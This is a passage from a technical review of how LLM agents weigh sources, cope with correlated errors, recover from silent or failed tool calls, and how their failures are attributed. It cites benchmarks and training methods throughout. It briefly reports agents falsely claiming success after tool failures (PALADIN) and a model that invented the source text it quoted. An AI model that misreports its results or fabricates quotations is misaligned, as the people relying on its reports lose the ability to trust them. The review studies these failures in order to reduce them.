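Under these criteria, an answer handles a conflict well only if it names the sources on each side and either gives a good reason for preferring one or admits that the evidence can't settle the question. The criteria rank official documents above independent research institutions, followed by credible media, company statements and personal blogs. They also favour recent sources for facts that change quickly, and direct confirmation over prediction. This ranking is a reasonable default, but it doesn't suit every question. A company's own website, for example, is usually the best source for its current prices.

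Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,160 examples to test whether models can apply these criteria to other agents' answers. Qwen3-4B got 38.3% of its verdicts exactly right before training and 83.9% afterwards. More reasoning sometimes made untrained models worse. For example, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52.9% to 41.6% when it moved from medium to high reasoning effort.

The team then used the trained judge to reward an 8-billion-parameter model for better use of sources. Another model assessed its answers to 512 questions before and after this training, counting each answer once, at its first failure.

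| First failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| Only one source | 42 | 4 |
| Several sources, one root | 123 | 172 |
| Conflict ignored | 63 | 110 |
| Poor summary or attribution | 53 | 123 |
| Poor weighing of conflicting sources | 20 | 33 |
| None | 25 | 50 |

The number of fully successful answers doubled, but most of the change came from adding citations. The failure rate fell from 43% to 35% among answers that reached the test for independent sources, and from 39% to 35% among those that reached the test for ignored conflicts. The model had to work from a fixed set of retrieved documents, so it couldn't search for an independent source when they all traced back to the same original source.

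### Whether merging sources helps

Adding poor sources can also make answers worse. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) had five models check claims using evidence from Wikipedia, Google and PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Their system searched for each claim and its opposite to find evidence on both sides, then merged the results.

Searching for the opposite claim usually improved accuracy. Biswas and Uzuner also conclude that merging sources typically beats using any single one, but their figures only partly support this. For one of the four datasets, the published comparison uses single-source scores from before they added the opposite claims. When the single-source scores also include these searches, merging beats the best single source in only 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

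Merging the three sources did worst on LIAR, a set of political claims. Llama 405B reached 41.5% accuracy with Google alone, 25.6% with Wikipedia alone, 20.3% with PubMed alone and 32.0% with all three. PubMed's biomedical abstracts contain little about politics, and the system didn't weight the sources by their reliability.

The models were more confident when Wikipedia, PubMed and Google led to the same verdict. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because Google can return a Wikipedia article or a PubMed abstract. The system removed duplicate sentences but didn't check whether different sentences came from the same origin.

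### Testing independence in practice

An agent can often find a shared origin by tracing each report backwards. Zhao and colleagues treat reports as dependent if they repeat the same press release, paraphrase one another without new investigation, or use the same dataset. Warning signs include nearly identical wording, the same unusual figures, and a phrase such as "according to" followed by the same agency. Two reporters who separately interview witnesses to one event count as independent. Counting websites isn't a useful substitute for tracing reports, because real search results nearly always come from several sites.

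For scientific papers, *AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) scores sources for shared authors, shared institutions and closeness in the citation network, then gives less weight to those that overlap. The system collected 11 sources on a disputed claim of a quantum-computing advantage. Four of them were supporting papers that each shared at least four authors with the six-author paper that made the claim.

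Du and colleagues' system also compares a paper's claims about its references with what those references report, which can reveal an exaggeration passed from paper to paper. Closeness in the citation network is a weaker signal, because a paper that refutes another will normally cite it, and a simple measure of closeness could therefore discount the refutation the agent needs.

The best evidence of whether two tools' errors are independent comes from comparing their mistakes. Suppose two inventory tools answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an item is in stock, and somebody later checks the shelves and finds that each tool was wrong 200 times. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 40 of the same questions, and they should be right about 94% of the time when they agree. If both were wrong on 150 of the same questions, they agreed on 900 questions and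 were right on 750 of those, or 83%. One tool alone is right 80% of the time, so in this case checking it against the second adds very little.

This comparison needs many verified answers. With only 50 questions, independent tools would both be wrong on about two, which is too few to distinguish chance from a shared fault. A quicker test is to change a harmless test record in the first tool's database and see whether the second tool's result changes too. A change shows that the tools share data, but the lack of one doesn't rule that out, because one of them may update later.

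### When asking again adds little

Asking a language model the same question several times and taking a vote or an average reduces the errors that vary between samples. It doesn't correct errors from a false belief or a misreading that affects every sample, just as repeating a tool call doesn't help when the tool reads the same bad record each time.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On one set of tests, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with the 12.7% expected by chance. On another, they did so 60% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, so two models aren't good checks on each other just because both are accurate.

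A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Giving the weakest model as much weight as the strongest may also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

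*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents shared errors with the formula

$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

where $U$ is common to all models, $\xi_j$ is specific to model $j$, both have a variance of 1, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two models. If $Z_j$ is the error in a numerical estimate, averaging $n$ models gives an error with variance $\rho+(1-\rho)/n$. The second part shrinks as $n$ grows, but the first never does.

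*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that when small language models make rough numerical estimates, the average correlation between different models' errors is 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to outliers. At a correlation of 0.65, an average of 15 models is only as accurate as an average of 1.5 independent ones, and adding more models would never raise that figure above 1.54.

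Repetition works better when each attempt gathers new evidence, which may be why a vote over ten separate attempts helped Ou and colleagues' browsing agents. But agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper also finds that models adopt an outside error more readily when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible, and a second copy of the same model is likely to produce exactly that error.

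A less accurate source can therefore be a better check than a more accurate one if it is independent of the first source. Suppose the shop's first source is right 80% of the time and reports yes. A yes from an exact copy of that source leaves the probability at 0.80, but a yes from an independent source that is right only 70% of the time raises it to 0.90.

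## Recovering from failed tools and training for them

An agent that suspects a bad result still has to choose what to do about it. The right response depends on the fault.

| Response | When it suits | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The fault is temporary | The inventory service is restarting, so the agent waits a minute and calls again |
| Repair the call | The agent made the mistake | The service rejects `itm="kettle"`, and the agent corrects the parameter's name |
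| Switch tool | The tool has gone, but an equivalent exists | A supplier has closed its price feed, so the agent reads the price on the supplier's website |
| Replan | No single tool can replace the lost one | The agent works out today's stock from yesterday's count, deliveries and sales |
| Ask | A person has information or authority that the agent lacks | Two counts disagree, and the owner can send somebody to count the boxes |
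| Stop and report | No safe route is left | The supplier has suspended the shop's account, so the agent reports that it placed no order |

An error code helps an agent choose how to recover. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) recommends rereading the tool's documentation after "400 Bad Request", because the call itself was wrong. After "403 Forbidden" the agent should stop, since another attempt won't change its permissions. After "404 Not Found" it should check the address and then try a different tool. A silent failure returns no error code, so the agent can act only on its own suspicion that something went wrong.

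### Retrying, and when it is dangerous

A retry can resolve a transient failure but not a permanent one, and the agent often doesn't know which it faces. Suppose 80% of an inventory service's failures are transient, and a retry after a suitable wait resolves a transient failure 70% of the time. Each failed retry then raises the probability that the failure is permanent, and the first raises it from 20% to about 45%.

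| Failed retries so far | Probability that the fault is transient | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 56% |
| 1 | 55% | 38% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 10% | 7% |

After three failed retries, the agent should usually try something else. For an unexplained server error, Vuddanti and colleagues recommend giving up after three or four attempts and using exponential backoff, which means increasing the wait before each attempt, typically by doubling it. Without these waits, several retries can happen within a few seconds and all fall in the same outage.

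Repeating a stock query is harmless, but repeating an action with side effects may not be. Suppose an agent orders 50 kettles and automatically resends the order if `place_order` times out. If 40% of timeouts happen after the supplier has received the order, the agent will buy 100 kettles in 40% of the cases where it resends.

A safer agent looks for the order first and resends it only if it isn't there. Some services also accept an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request, and process only one request with each label. The agent can then retry without placing a duplicate order. Without a key or a reliable way to look up the order, the agent should ask the owner.

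### When to check before acting

The shop could avoid many bad orders by checking every result, but checks cost time and money. A check is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{wrong})\times P(\text{check catches it}\mid\text{wrong})\times \text{loss}>\text{cost of the check}$$

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. Suppose a stock count has a 5% chance of being wrong, the check catches 80% of wrong counts, and a mistaken order costs $100. The check is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4. A second query that costs a cent or two easily passes this test, but a recount that takes $10 of somebody's time doesn't.

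The rule leaves out false alarms. If the check also flags 5% of correct counts and each false alarm costs $10, false alarms cost about 48 cents per count, which lowers the check's value to about $3.52. The rule also assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss. If the agent checks after placing the order and cancelling costs $30, catching the error can save only $70.

How much a check is worth depends on what the agent already knows. In Kraishan's trials, an agent's expressed doubt was weak evidence of a corrupted value, enough to raise a 5% probability of corruption to about 10%. A check would be worth about $8 after the agent expresses doubt and a little over $2 otherwise, so a $5 check makes sense only in the first case.

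After a count passes one check, the chance that it is wrong falls from 5% to about 1%. A second, independent check is then worth about 83 cents.

### How often agents recover

ToolMaze measures whether agents choose the right response. Zhu and colleagues represent each task as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which the nodes are tool calls and the arrows show which outputs feed into later calls, without loops. The tasks have four levels of complexity:

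- C1 is a single chain of calls. If a tool fails permanently, the agent can only stop and report it.
- C2 has a step with a substitute, which may be one tool or several used together.
- C3 has a group of calls that only another group can replace.
- C4 combines several such choices in one task.

The 400 tasks use 270 simulated tools and need an average of 5.3 calls at C1 and 11.0 at C4. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four types of fault (explicit or silent, and transient or permanent). When several tools can do the same job, the software applies the fault to whichever one the agent calls first and leaves the others working, so the agent can't avoid the fault by luck.

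The perturbation recovery rate is the share of runs with a fault where the agent responded correctly by retrying after a transient fault, taking another route, or stopping when no route existed. This is a looser standard than reaching the correct end state, because an agent can deal with the fault and fail later. A separate metric, recovery cost, penalises wasted calls. If the shortest way to finish after the fault takes four calls and the agent takes eight, the recovery cost is 0.5. A failed run has a recovery cost of 1.

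The table gives average recovery rates, in percent, for nine models given a prompt that warned of faults. The rates for silent faults are the rates for explicit faults minus the published gaps.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4 | 38.1 |
| Silent | 27.7 | 17.6 |

Average recovery fell from 59.8% for explicit faults to 22.6% for silent ones. This is a relative drop of 62%. The paper describes it as a fall of about 37%, but that figure is in percentage points. The gap is smaller for permanent faults only because agents handled even the explicit ones badly.

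With silent transient faults, the warning raised the share of tasks completed from 5.8% to 27.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 6.8% to 43.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% when nothing went wrong. Kraishan found no such benefit from telling agents to check their results, but tested a different kind of fault. ToolMaze's silent faults include physically impossible values, missing fields and internal contradictions, which a warned agent can find.

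The ToolMaze warning also told agents to stop and report if they couldn't complete a step, while the standard prompt told them to complete every part of the task. Some of the improvement on permanent faults may come from allowing agents to stop. Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with faults, so the experiment doesn't show how often the warning makes agents reject correct results.

Agents recovered best at C2, where they had a simple substitute. At C3 and C4 they recovered less often and wasted more calls, although they had alternatives there too.

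Larger models were better at both ordinary tasks and recovery, but recovery improved more slowly with size. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 17.85 percentage points in success on fault-free tasks and 4.88 points in recovery, a 3.66-fold difference. Six models is a small sample, and they come from several developers. The three Qwen models completed 41.5%, 42.3% and 42.0% of fault-free tasks with the standard prompt, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as either of the others. Much of the trend must therefore come from differences between model families, which vary in training as well as size.

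*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) also reports a fault in ToolMaze itself. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the benchmark ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the context, so the model later treated the skipped calls as if they had run. The paper corrected this and reran the affected cases. Some failures in the original results may therefore have come from the test software.

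### What faults cost over a whole task

For AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues added faults to existing benchmarks. They used a language model to write the noise and repeatedly revised its prompt, $\theta$, to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent such as o3:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{deg}}\bigl(A_{\text{ref}},\mathcal G(x;\theta)\bigr)\quad\text{while the task remains solvable}$$

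Here $x$ is a user's message or a tool result, $\mathcal G$ is the model that rewrites it, $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference agent and $\mathcal L_{\text{deg}}$ is the loss in its performance. The team then froze the prompt and used it for every agent. They checked each step of the trajectory as well as the outcome, to identify agents that reached the right answer after the noise had misled them.

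Average accuracy fell by 20.8% relative to runs without noise. That figure combines noise in tool results with noise in users' instructions, such as contradictions and irrelevant details. The table separates the two for some of the models on τ²-bench and gives success rates in percent.

| Model | No noise | User noise | Tool noise | Relative loss from tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 72 | 61 | 25 |
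| o3 | 70 | 68 | 57 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 73 | 65 | 57 | 22 |
| Qwen3-Max, reasoning | 87 | 78 | 56 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 58 | 50 | 31 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 50 | 30 | 46 |

Tool noise hurt every model in the table more than user noise did. A model can often guess what a confused customer meant, but it can't guess a missing stock count in the same way. Qwen3-Max scored highest without noise but lost more than a third of its score when noise was added, so a ranking on clean tools can mislead a shop choosing an agent.

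Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are mostly less robust than others because they build elaborate explanations around the noise. Their scores only partly support this. On τ²-bench, tool noise lowered the success rate of reasoning models by an average of 31%, compared with 38% for other models. On search questions, the drop was larger for reasoning models, at 22% compared with 18%.

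Noise did the most harm in the middle of a task, possibly because the agent is still cautious at the start and has few decisions left at the end.

Tasks become even harder when the agent must find its own tools. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 327 retail tasks and a search function over 1,665 tools. In some runs, it replaced useful tools with others that returned an error, returned a wrong value without warning, or did a similar but different job, but it always left at least one way to reach the answer.

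GPT-5.4 answered 51.90% of the questions correctly when no tools were blocked, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.36% when that route was the longest one. Whenever an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times. Most models gained less than five percentage points, even though this prompt hinted that their answer was wrong, which an agent in real use wouldn't be told.

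In failed runs with blocked tools, agents made 71.1% of their unproductive calls after they had already found at least one tool that would have brought them closer to the answer. They tended to choose tools they had found recently instead.

Silent failures reduced accuracy more than either of the other two kinds of block on its own. After calling a silently failing tool, agents passed its value to a later call in 42.2% of cases, compared with none for explicit errors. The wrong values could be obvious, as in the paper's example of a refund status of "tuna".

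AgentNoiseBench found the opposite, with execution failures doing more harm than any other type of tool noise. Differences in benchmark design may explain this. ToolMaze and PlanBench-XL include other ways to complete a task when a tool breaks, so an error message can help the agent by prompting it to try one. AgentNoiseBench keeps tasks solvable, but the benchmarks it modifies may have fewer spare tools. Keeping tasks solvable also limits how misleading its wrong results can be.

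Models also differ in how they fail. In PlanBench-XL's blocked tasks, most of GPT-5.4's failed runs ended with a statement that it couldn't provide the answer, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's usually ended with a wrong value. Both count as zero in the accuracy score, but in the shop a missing answer takes up a few minutes of the owner's time, while a wrong value may lead to an unwanted order.

### Training agents to recover

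Most training examples show tools that work, so models rarely see how to respond when a tool fails. Vuddanti and colleagues built PALADIN to train models to recover from these failures. They took records of agents using tools, cut each failed record off at its first error, and had GPT-5 write a continuation in which the agent recovers. They then fine-tuned four models to imitate the resulting examples, which numbered more than 50,000, with an extra term in the training objective for the words that describe the recovery.

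PALADIN also uses a list of more than 55 known failures at run time. When a tool returns an error, PALADIN finds the most similar failure on the list and applies the matching response. The table shows how much this lookup contributes, measured by the percentage of failures from which each model recovered.

| Model | Original model | Trained on successful runs | PALADIN without lookup | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
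| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 81.2 | 96.1 |

For three of the models, the recovery examples added 29 to 40 percentage points over training on successful runs. But for Llama they added nothing, and the whole advantage came from the lookup list, which a developer could build without training a model.

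PALADIN's agents also falsely claimed success less often. Llama did so after 82.4% of failures before training and 19.3% afterwards. Three of the four models took more steps after training, with Llama's average rising from about 2.3 to 3.1 per task, while Qwen's fell from about 3.2 to 2.8.

These results depend heavily on GPT-5, which wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the answers against guidelines that listed the expected responses. An agent trained to imitate GPT-5 may score better in this setup than it would with real services.

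It is unclear whether PALADIN makes agents worse when tools work, because its overall success rate mixes runs with and without faults. The evidence on unfamiliar faults is also weak. Vuddanti and colleagues report recovery rates above 79% on errors missing from the lookup list, but these rates match those in the last column of the table after rounding, so they may not be separate results.

Imitation has another limit, which is that a model's mistakes change as it improves while its examples stay the same. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, instead train a model on errors it has just made. They start from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at a task. Each attempt $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and training makes the attempt more or less likely according to

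$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If every attempt fails equally badly, every $\hat A_i$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task.

Fission-GRPO takes a failed call, adds an error message and has the model try again several times from that point. For example, the shop's agent might order "fifty" kettles and get a message that the quantity must be a number. Some of the new attempts will probably succeed, which gives the model something to learn from. A second model writes the messages for mistakes in content. It receives the correct call with instructions not to reveal it, and human raters judged that 96% of its sampled messages complied.

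On the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, Fission-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 46.75%, from 42.75% with ordinary GRPO. The model's recovery rate after an error rose by 5.7 percentage points. Its success rate in runs without errors also rose, by 1.75 points, so learning to recover did not make it worse at ordinary calls. Fission-GRPO still did better than ordinary GRPO when both had the same number of training updates, so the gain doesn't come just from more training. With a generic error message, accuracy was 44.00%, which suggests that specific messages account for much of the improvement.

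The benefit carried over to tools that the model had not trained on. Qwen3-8B scored 2.5 to 12.2 points higher with this training than with ordinary GRPO across five sets of customer-service tasks from τ-bench and τ²-bench. However, the training covers mistakes in the agent's own calls that produce an error message. It does not teach the agent to question a wrong result that arrives without one, such as a stock count of 12 when the warehouse holds 212.

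*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) adds noise to both user instructions and tool results during training. Standard reinforcement learning improved agents on clean benchmarks, but much of the gain disappeared when the tests contained noise. Training with noise made agents more robust in noisy tests and also improved their scores on clean ones. The paper suggests this is because varied, imperfect interactions discourage an agent from relying on everything going to plan. However, if the test noise resembles the training noise, success doesn't show that the agent can handle a new kind of fault.

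Training with too many faults could also make an agent too suspicious. Suppose half of the results are wrong in training, but only 5% are wrong in the shop where the agent is used. Suppose also that the agent sees a faint sign of trouble, one that is 2.2 times as likely to appear with a wrong result as with a correct one. An agent that has learned the training rate would treat the result as 69% likely to be wrong, when the correct figure is about 10%. Such an agent would reject correct results that look odd. Good scores on clean benchmarks are some reassurance, but those benchmarks may contain few results of this kind.

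### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

All these benchmarks use artificial faults, and real ones may behave differently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PlanBench-XL's blocked tools are simpler than failures in real systems, and ToolMaze leaves out cascades, in which one silent error sets off others. ToolMaze also ensures that if a task has a substitute tool, the substitute works. In practice, a tool and its substitute can fail together, as when a shop's two price feeds depend on the same supplier database. AgentNoiseBench takes its noise categories from real logs, but it tunes the noise to cause harm, whereas real faults such as server outages are not tuned that way.

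Artificial faults are useful because the researcher knows what went wrong and what the right result was. Real silent failures often go unnoticed, so a collection of recorded failures would leave out many of the most important ones.

The objection weakens the evidence from high scores after training more than the evidence from low scores. An agent that passes on obviously absurd values will probably miss plausible ones too, but a trained agent may have learned to recognise only the crude faults. The size of a drop is also a poor guide to everyday reliability, which depends on how often faults occur. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate in ToolMaze fell from 77% to about 6% with a silent fault and no warning, but if only one task in a hundred contained such a fault, its overall success rate would fall by less than a percentage point.

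A more convincing test would leave an entire kind of fault, such as stale prices, out of training and check whether the agent can still handle it. It would also include failures replayed from the shop's own logs, and correct results that look wrong so that the agent can't do well by rejecting anything unusual.

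## Telling tool faults from model errors

Suppose the shop receives 50 kettles that nobody needed. The agent's log contains a stock count, a sales forecast, a supplier's price and the order. The owner could replace the inventory system, rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to another model, but some of these changes wouldn't prevent the next bad order. To choose among them, the owner has to work out which component caused the failure, which is called attribution.

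*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends looking for the earliest failure supported by evidence in the log. It warns that blaming the last visible error confuses detecting a failure with finding its cause. For example, if a forecast was absurd because it used a stock count of 12 when the warehouse held 212, a better forecasting tool wouldn't have helped.

### Correcting one result and running again

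A developer can test whether the count caused the order by restarting the agent from just before it read the count, with 12 changed to 212 and everything else the same. Agents don't behave the same way every time, so the developer needs many runs with each count. If the agent succeeds at a rate of $p_0$ with the original count and $p_1$ with the corrected one, the fault lowers the success rate by $p_1-p_0$.

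Suppose, with invented rates, that $p_0$ is 20% and $p_1$ is 80%. The wrong count then lowers the success rate by 60 percentage points. Out of 100 runs with the wrong count, 80 fail, but 20 would fail with the right count. If correcting the count never turns a success into a failure, the wrong count caused 60 of the 80 failures, so there is a 75% chance that it caused the failure of the order that has already happened.

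A single rerun can mislead. In this example, one run with the corrected count fails 20% of the time, and the developer would then wrongly conclude that the inventory system wasn't at fault. The opposite mistake can be more common. Suppose the agent fails at another task 40% of the time, whatever count it receives. After a failure, one rerun with a different count succeeds 60% of the time, and the developer would then blame a tool whose result made no difference. Real agents do vary this much. In Kraishan's trials, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

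The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. With 20 runs of each kind, the estimate of the 60-point effect has a margin of error of about 25 points, which is small enough to identify the count as the cause. For a fault that lowers the success rate from 70% to 60%, an 80% chance of detection takes about 350 runs of each kind.

Correcting one result at a time can also miss a cause. If the count and a sales report both draw on the same bad record, the agent may still place the order after the developer corrects only one of them. Neither source then seems to have caused the order, and the developer finds the fault only by correcting both.

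Some faults don't require reruns. ChurnBench, for example, identifies errors from stale data by calculation alone.

### Cause and responsibility

A rerun can show which change would have prevented the bad order, but not who should have made that change. In the shop, changing one part of the system might have prevented the order even if the fault lay in another part.

| What happened | A change that prevents the order | Who should act |
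|---|---|---|
| The tool reported 12 instead of 212, and the agent had no way to tell | Correct the count | Whoever runs the inventory system |
| The tool reported −3, and the agent ordered more | Correct the count, or make the agent reject it | Both the tool's owner and the agent's developer |
| The tool reported 12 cartons of ten, but its documentation says that it counts units | Correct the documentation | Whoever wrote the documentation |
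| The tool reported 212, and the agent ordered anyway | Change the agent's decision | The agent's developer |

In the carton example, replacing 12 with 120 would also prevent the order. A developer who tried only that change would conclude that the tool was faulty, although it reported what its designers intended.

Assigning responsibility for a failure requires a standard for what each part of the system should do, and it is fairer to set that standard before looking at the failures. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, set such a standard in advance for agents that look up values in the datasheets of electronic components. Under their rules, wrong content from a tool counts as that tool's error. Choosing the wrong tool or none, dropping the conditions attached to a value, and skipping the cross-check count as errors in the model's reasoning.

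One of the team's own cases shows how such rules can misclassify a failure. During development, a Qwen model gave the right value for every question without opening a datasheet, and made up the source text it quoted. The team had asked for answers in a fixed format, and the software running the model enforced that format from the first token, which blocked the token that begins a tool call. Read literally, the rules would count this as a model error because the model called no tool. But the model began to use its tools when the team removed the setting, so the setting was the cause.

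Ye and Lin also wrote a program that applies the rules to a log, and compared its labels with a person's for 27 runs. The two agreed on 24. The person found problems in six runs, so a program that never reported a problem would have agreed on the other 21. Theirs caught three of the six, and six runs are too few to show how well it works.

### Replaying a recorded run

A rerun is a fair test only if the other tool results stay the same. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a program that ensures this by recording the results and replaying them.

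1. In the clean run, the agent uses its real tools, and the program saves every result with the tool's name, the arguments and the position of the call.
2. In the faulted run, the agent receives the saved results again, except for one that the program alters.
3. In an optional third run, the developer adds a possible fix, such as automatic retries, and the program applies the same fault again.

If the altered result leads the agent to make a call that isn't in the recording, the call goes to the real tool.

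This procedure starts with a run without a fault and tests whether a fault would break it. The shop has the reverse problem: it starts with a failed run and wants to know whether the run would have succeeded with a correct result. It could use the same kind of recording, with 212 in place of the saved 12. But the agent would probably then make new calls, and the real tools may have changed since the original run. A new call could also place a real order, so Mazumder and Lia intend comparisons with live tools only for servers that are read-only or isolated from real systems.

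Five agent configurations each ran 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve kinds of fault. The best, using DeepSeek, passed 105, and the weakest, using Llama, passed 77. All five did worst when a tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without reporting an error. The DeepSeek agent passed 29 of these 40 scenarios and the Llama agent passed 13. For example, when asked for India's current population, three agents gave an altered result from the 2011 census as the current figure. The other two noticed the year in the result.

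Seeing which fix works can help identify the kind of fault. Automatic retries raised Llama's success rate on timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%, but with stale data Llama passed only three or four scenarios in ten, whatever fix the researchers tried. The 100% figure is partly due to the test design, because the program alters only one response and the retry therefore reaches a working tool. A retry wouldn't reach a working tool if the fault were permanent.

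When Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios with the same saved results, every one had the same outcome. They conclude that differences between runs come from the fault and not from chance. However, with no changes in 36 repeats, the true rate of change could still be as high as 8%. Consistent outcomes were also more likely because the agents ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next token, and because the comparison covered only broad outcomes such as pass or fail. A developer who tests an agent at ordinary settings should still repeat each run.

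### Diagnosing a fault from the log

Developers often have only the log of a failed run and cannot replay it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested whether language models can identify a fault from such a log. They used five multi-agent applications, including one that turns plain-language questions into database queries. They ran each application on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten kinds of injected fault, which produced 25 clean logs and 250 faulty ones. All the agents used the same model at temperature 0, and the team removed every trace of the injection from the logs.

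The best of five models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right kind of fault in 24.8% of the faulty logs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component in 31% of the logs that had one, and got both right in 22%. The table shows how often its top three guesses included the right fault, for six of the ten kinds.

| Fault | Right fault in the top three, out of 25 |
|---|---|
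| A tool returns an error | 24 |
| A request to another agent times out | 23 |
| A tool responds about 15 seconds late | 11 |
| A tool returns altered content | 4 |
| A call goes to the wrong tool | 3 |
| The agent repeats the same call | 2 |

The model recognised faults that came with an error message and missed most of the others. An ordinary program could easily catch some of those by counting identical calls or flagging long delays, but the team left building one for future work. Altered content would be harder for a program to catch.

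A second log, from a clean run of the same input, helped with some faults. It raised the share of slow tools that Qwen3-14B included in its top three by 35 percentage points. But the models that the team compared did 5 to 15 points worse with the clean log when the fault was altered content, the kind of silent failure that matters most to the shop.

A model's diagnosis can also change from one run to the next. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-pro again on the same logs, 48% of its first choices changed, although its overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

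Even a perfect diagnosis wouldn't show whether a fault changed the outcome, because the labels record only which fault the team injected. A tool that responds 15 seconds late may still return the right count, and the agent may then fail for another reason. To measure the fault's effect, the developer still has to compare success rates with and without it.

### Asking a model which step went wrong

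Another approach is to give a language model the log of a failed task and ask which step caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a dataset called Who&When to test this, with 184 labelled failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. They call a mistake by agent $i$ at step $t$ decisive if correcting it turns failure into success:

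$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1\quad\text{if}\quad Z(\tau)=1\ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

Here $\tau$ is the original trajectory, $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the trajectory after the correction, and $Z$ is 1 for a failed task and 0 for a successful one. If a task has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure.

The definition can blame a harmless mistake, because it also makes every step after the correction right. Suppose the shop's agent misspells "kettle", gets an error, fixes the spelling and later misreads the stock count. If the developer corrects the misspelling and every later step, the task succeeds, so the definition, taken literally, blames the misspelling. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a better version, in which the agent continues on its own after the correction. The agent would probably misread the count again, so the misspelling wouldn't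 count as the cause.

Neither definition separates tool faults from model errors well. In Who&When, only an agent's action can be a decisive mistake, so if a tool returns a wrong count, the error has to be attributed to an agent. In AgentHallu, a step combines the model's reasoning, its action and the tool's result, so naming the step doesn't show which of the three was wrong. AgentHallu also labels the type of error, but its tool-use category covers only misuse by the agent, such as a missing call or a wrong argument.

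People found the labelling difficult too. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. AgentHallu's annotators initially agreed on the responsible step 77.9% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of finding mistakes in the Who&When logs. They showed the model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent that made the mistake and 14.2% for naming the step where it happened. On a more complex, hand-built system, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%. Some of these attempts did worse than random guessing.

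AgentHallu contains 693 trajectories, 443 of which end in a wrong but plausible answer. For two of the 13 models tested, the table gives the percentage of error-causing steps that each model found.

| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 25.4 | 31.3 | 9.6 |
| Retrieval | 45.1 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Reasoning | 64.4 | 57.6 | 10.3 |
| Wrong information from the user | 50.7 | 39.7 | 7.4 |
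| Tool use | 14.6 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| All | 41.1 | 32.7 | 8.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall accuracy of the 13 models. Five commercial models averaged 11.6% accuracy on tool-use errors, a figure the paper's introduction incorrectly gives as Gemini 2.5 Pro's own. GPT-5 did worse than random guessing on these errors, and its overall accuracy fell from 40.3% on trajectories of up to five steps to 23.9% on those of eleven or more.

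These results probably understate how well judges do on ordinary failures, because Liu and colleagues removed every trajectory on which four test models fully agreed. The rise from 14.2% to 41.1% doesn't measure progress, since the two benchmarks contain different tasks and kinds of system.

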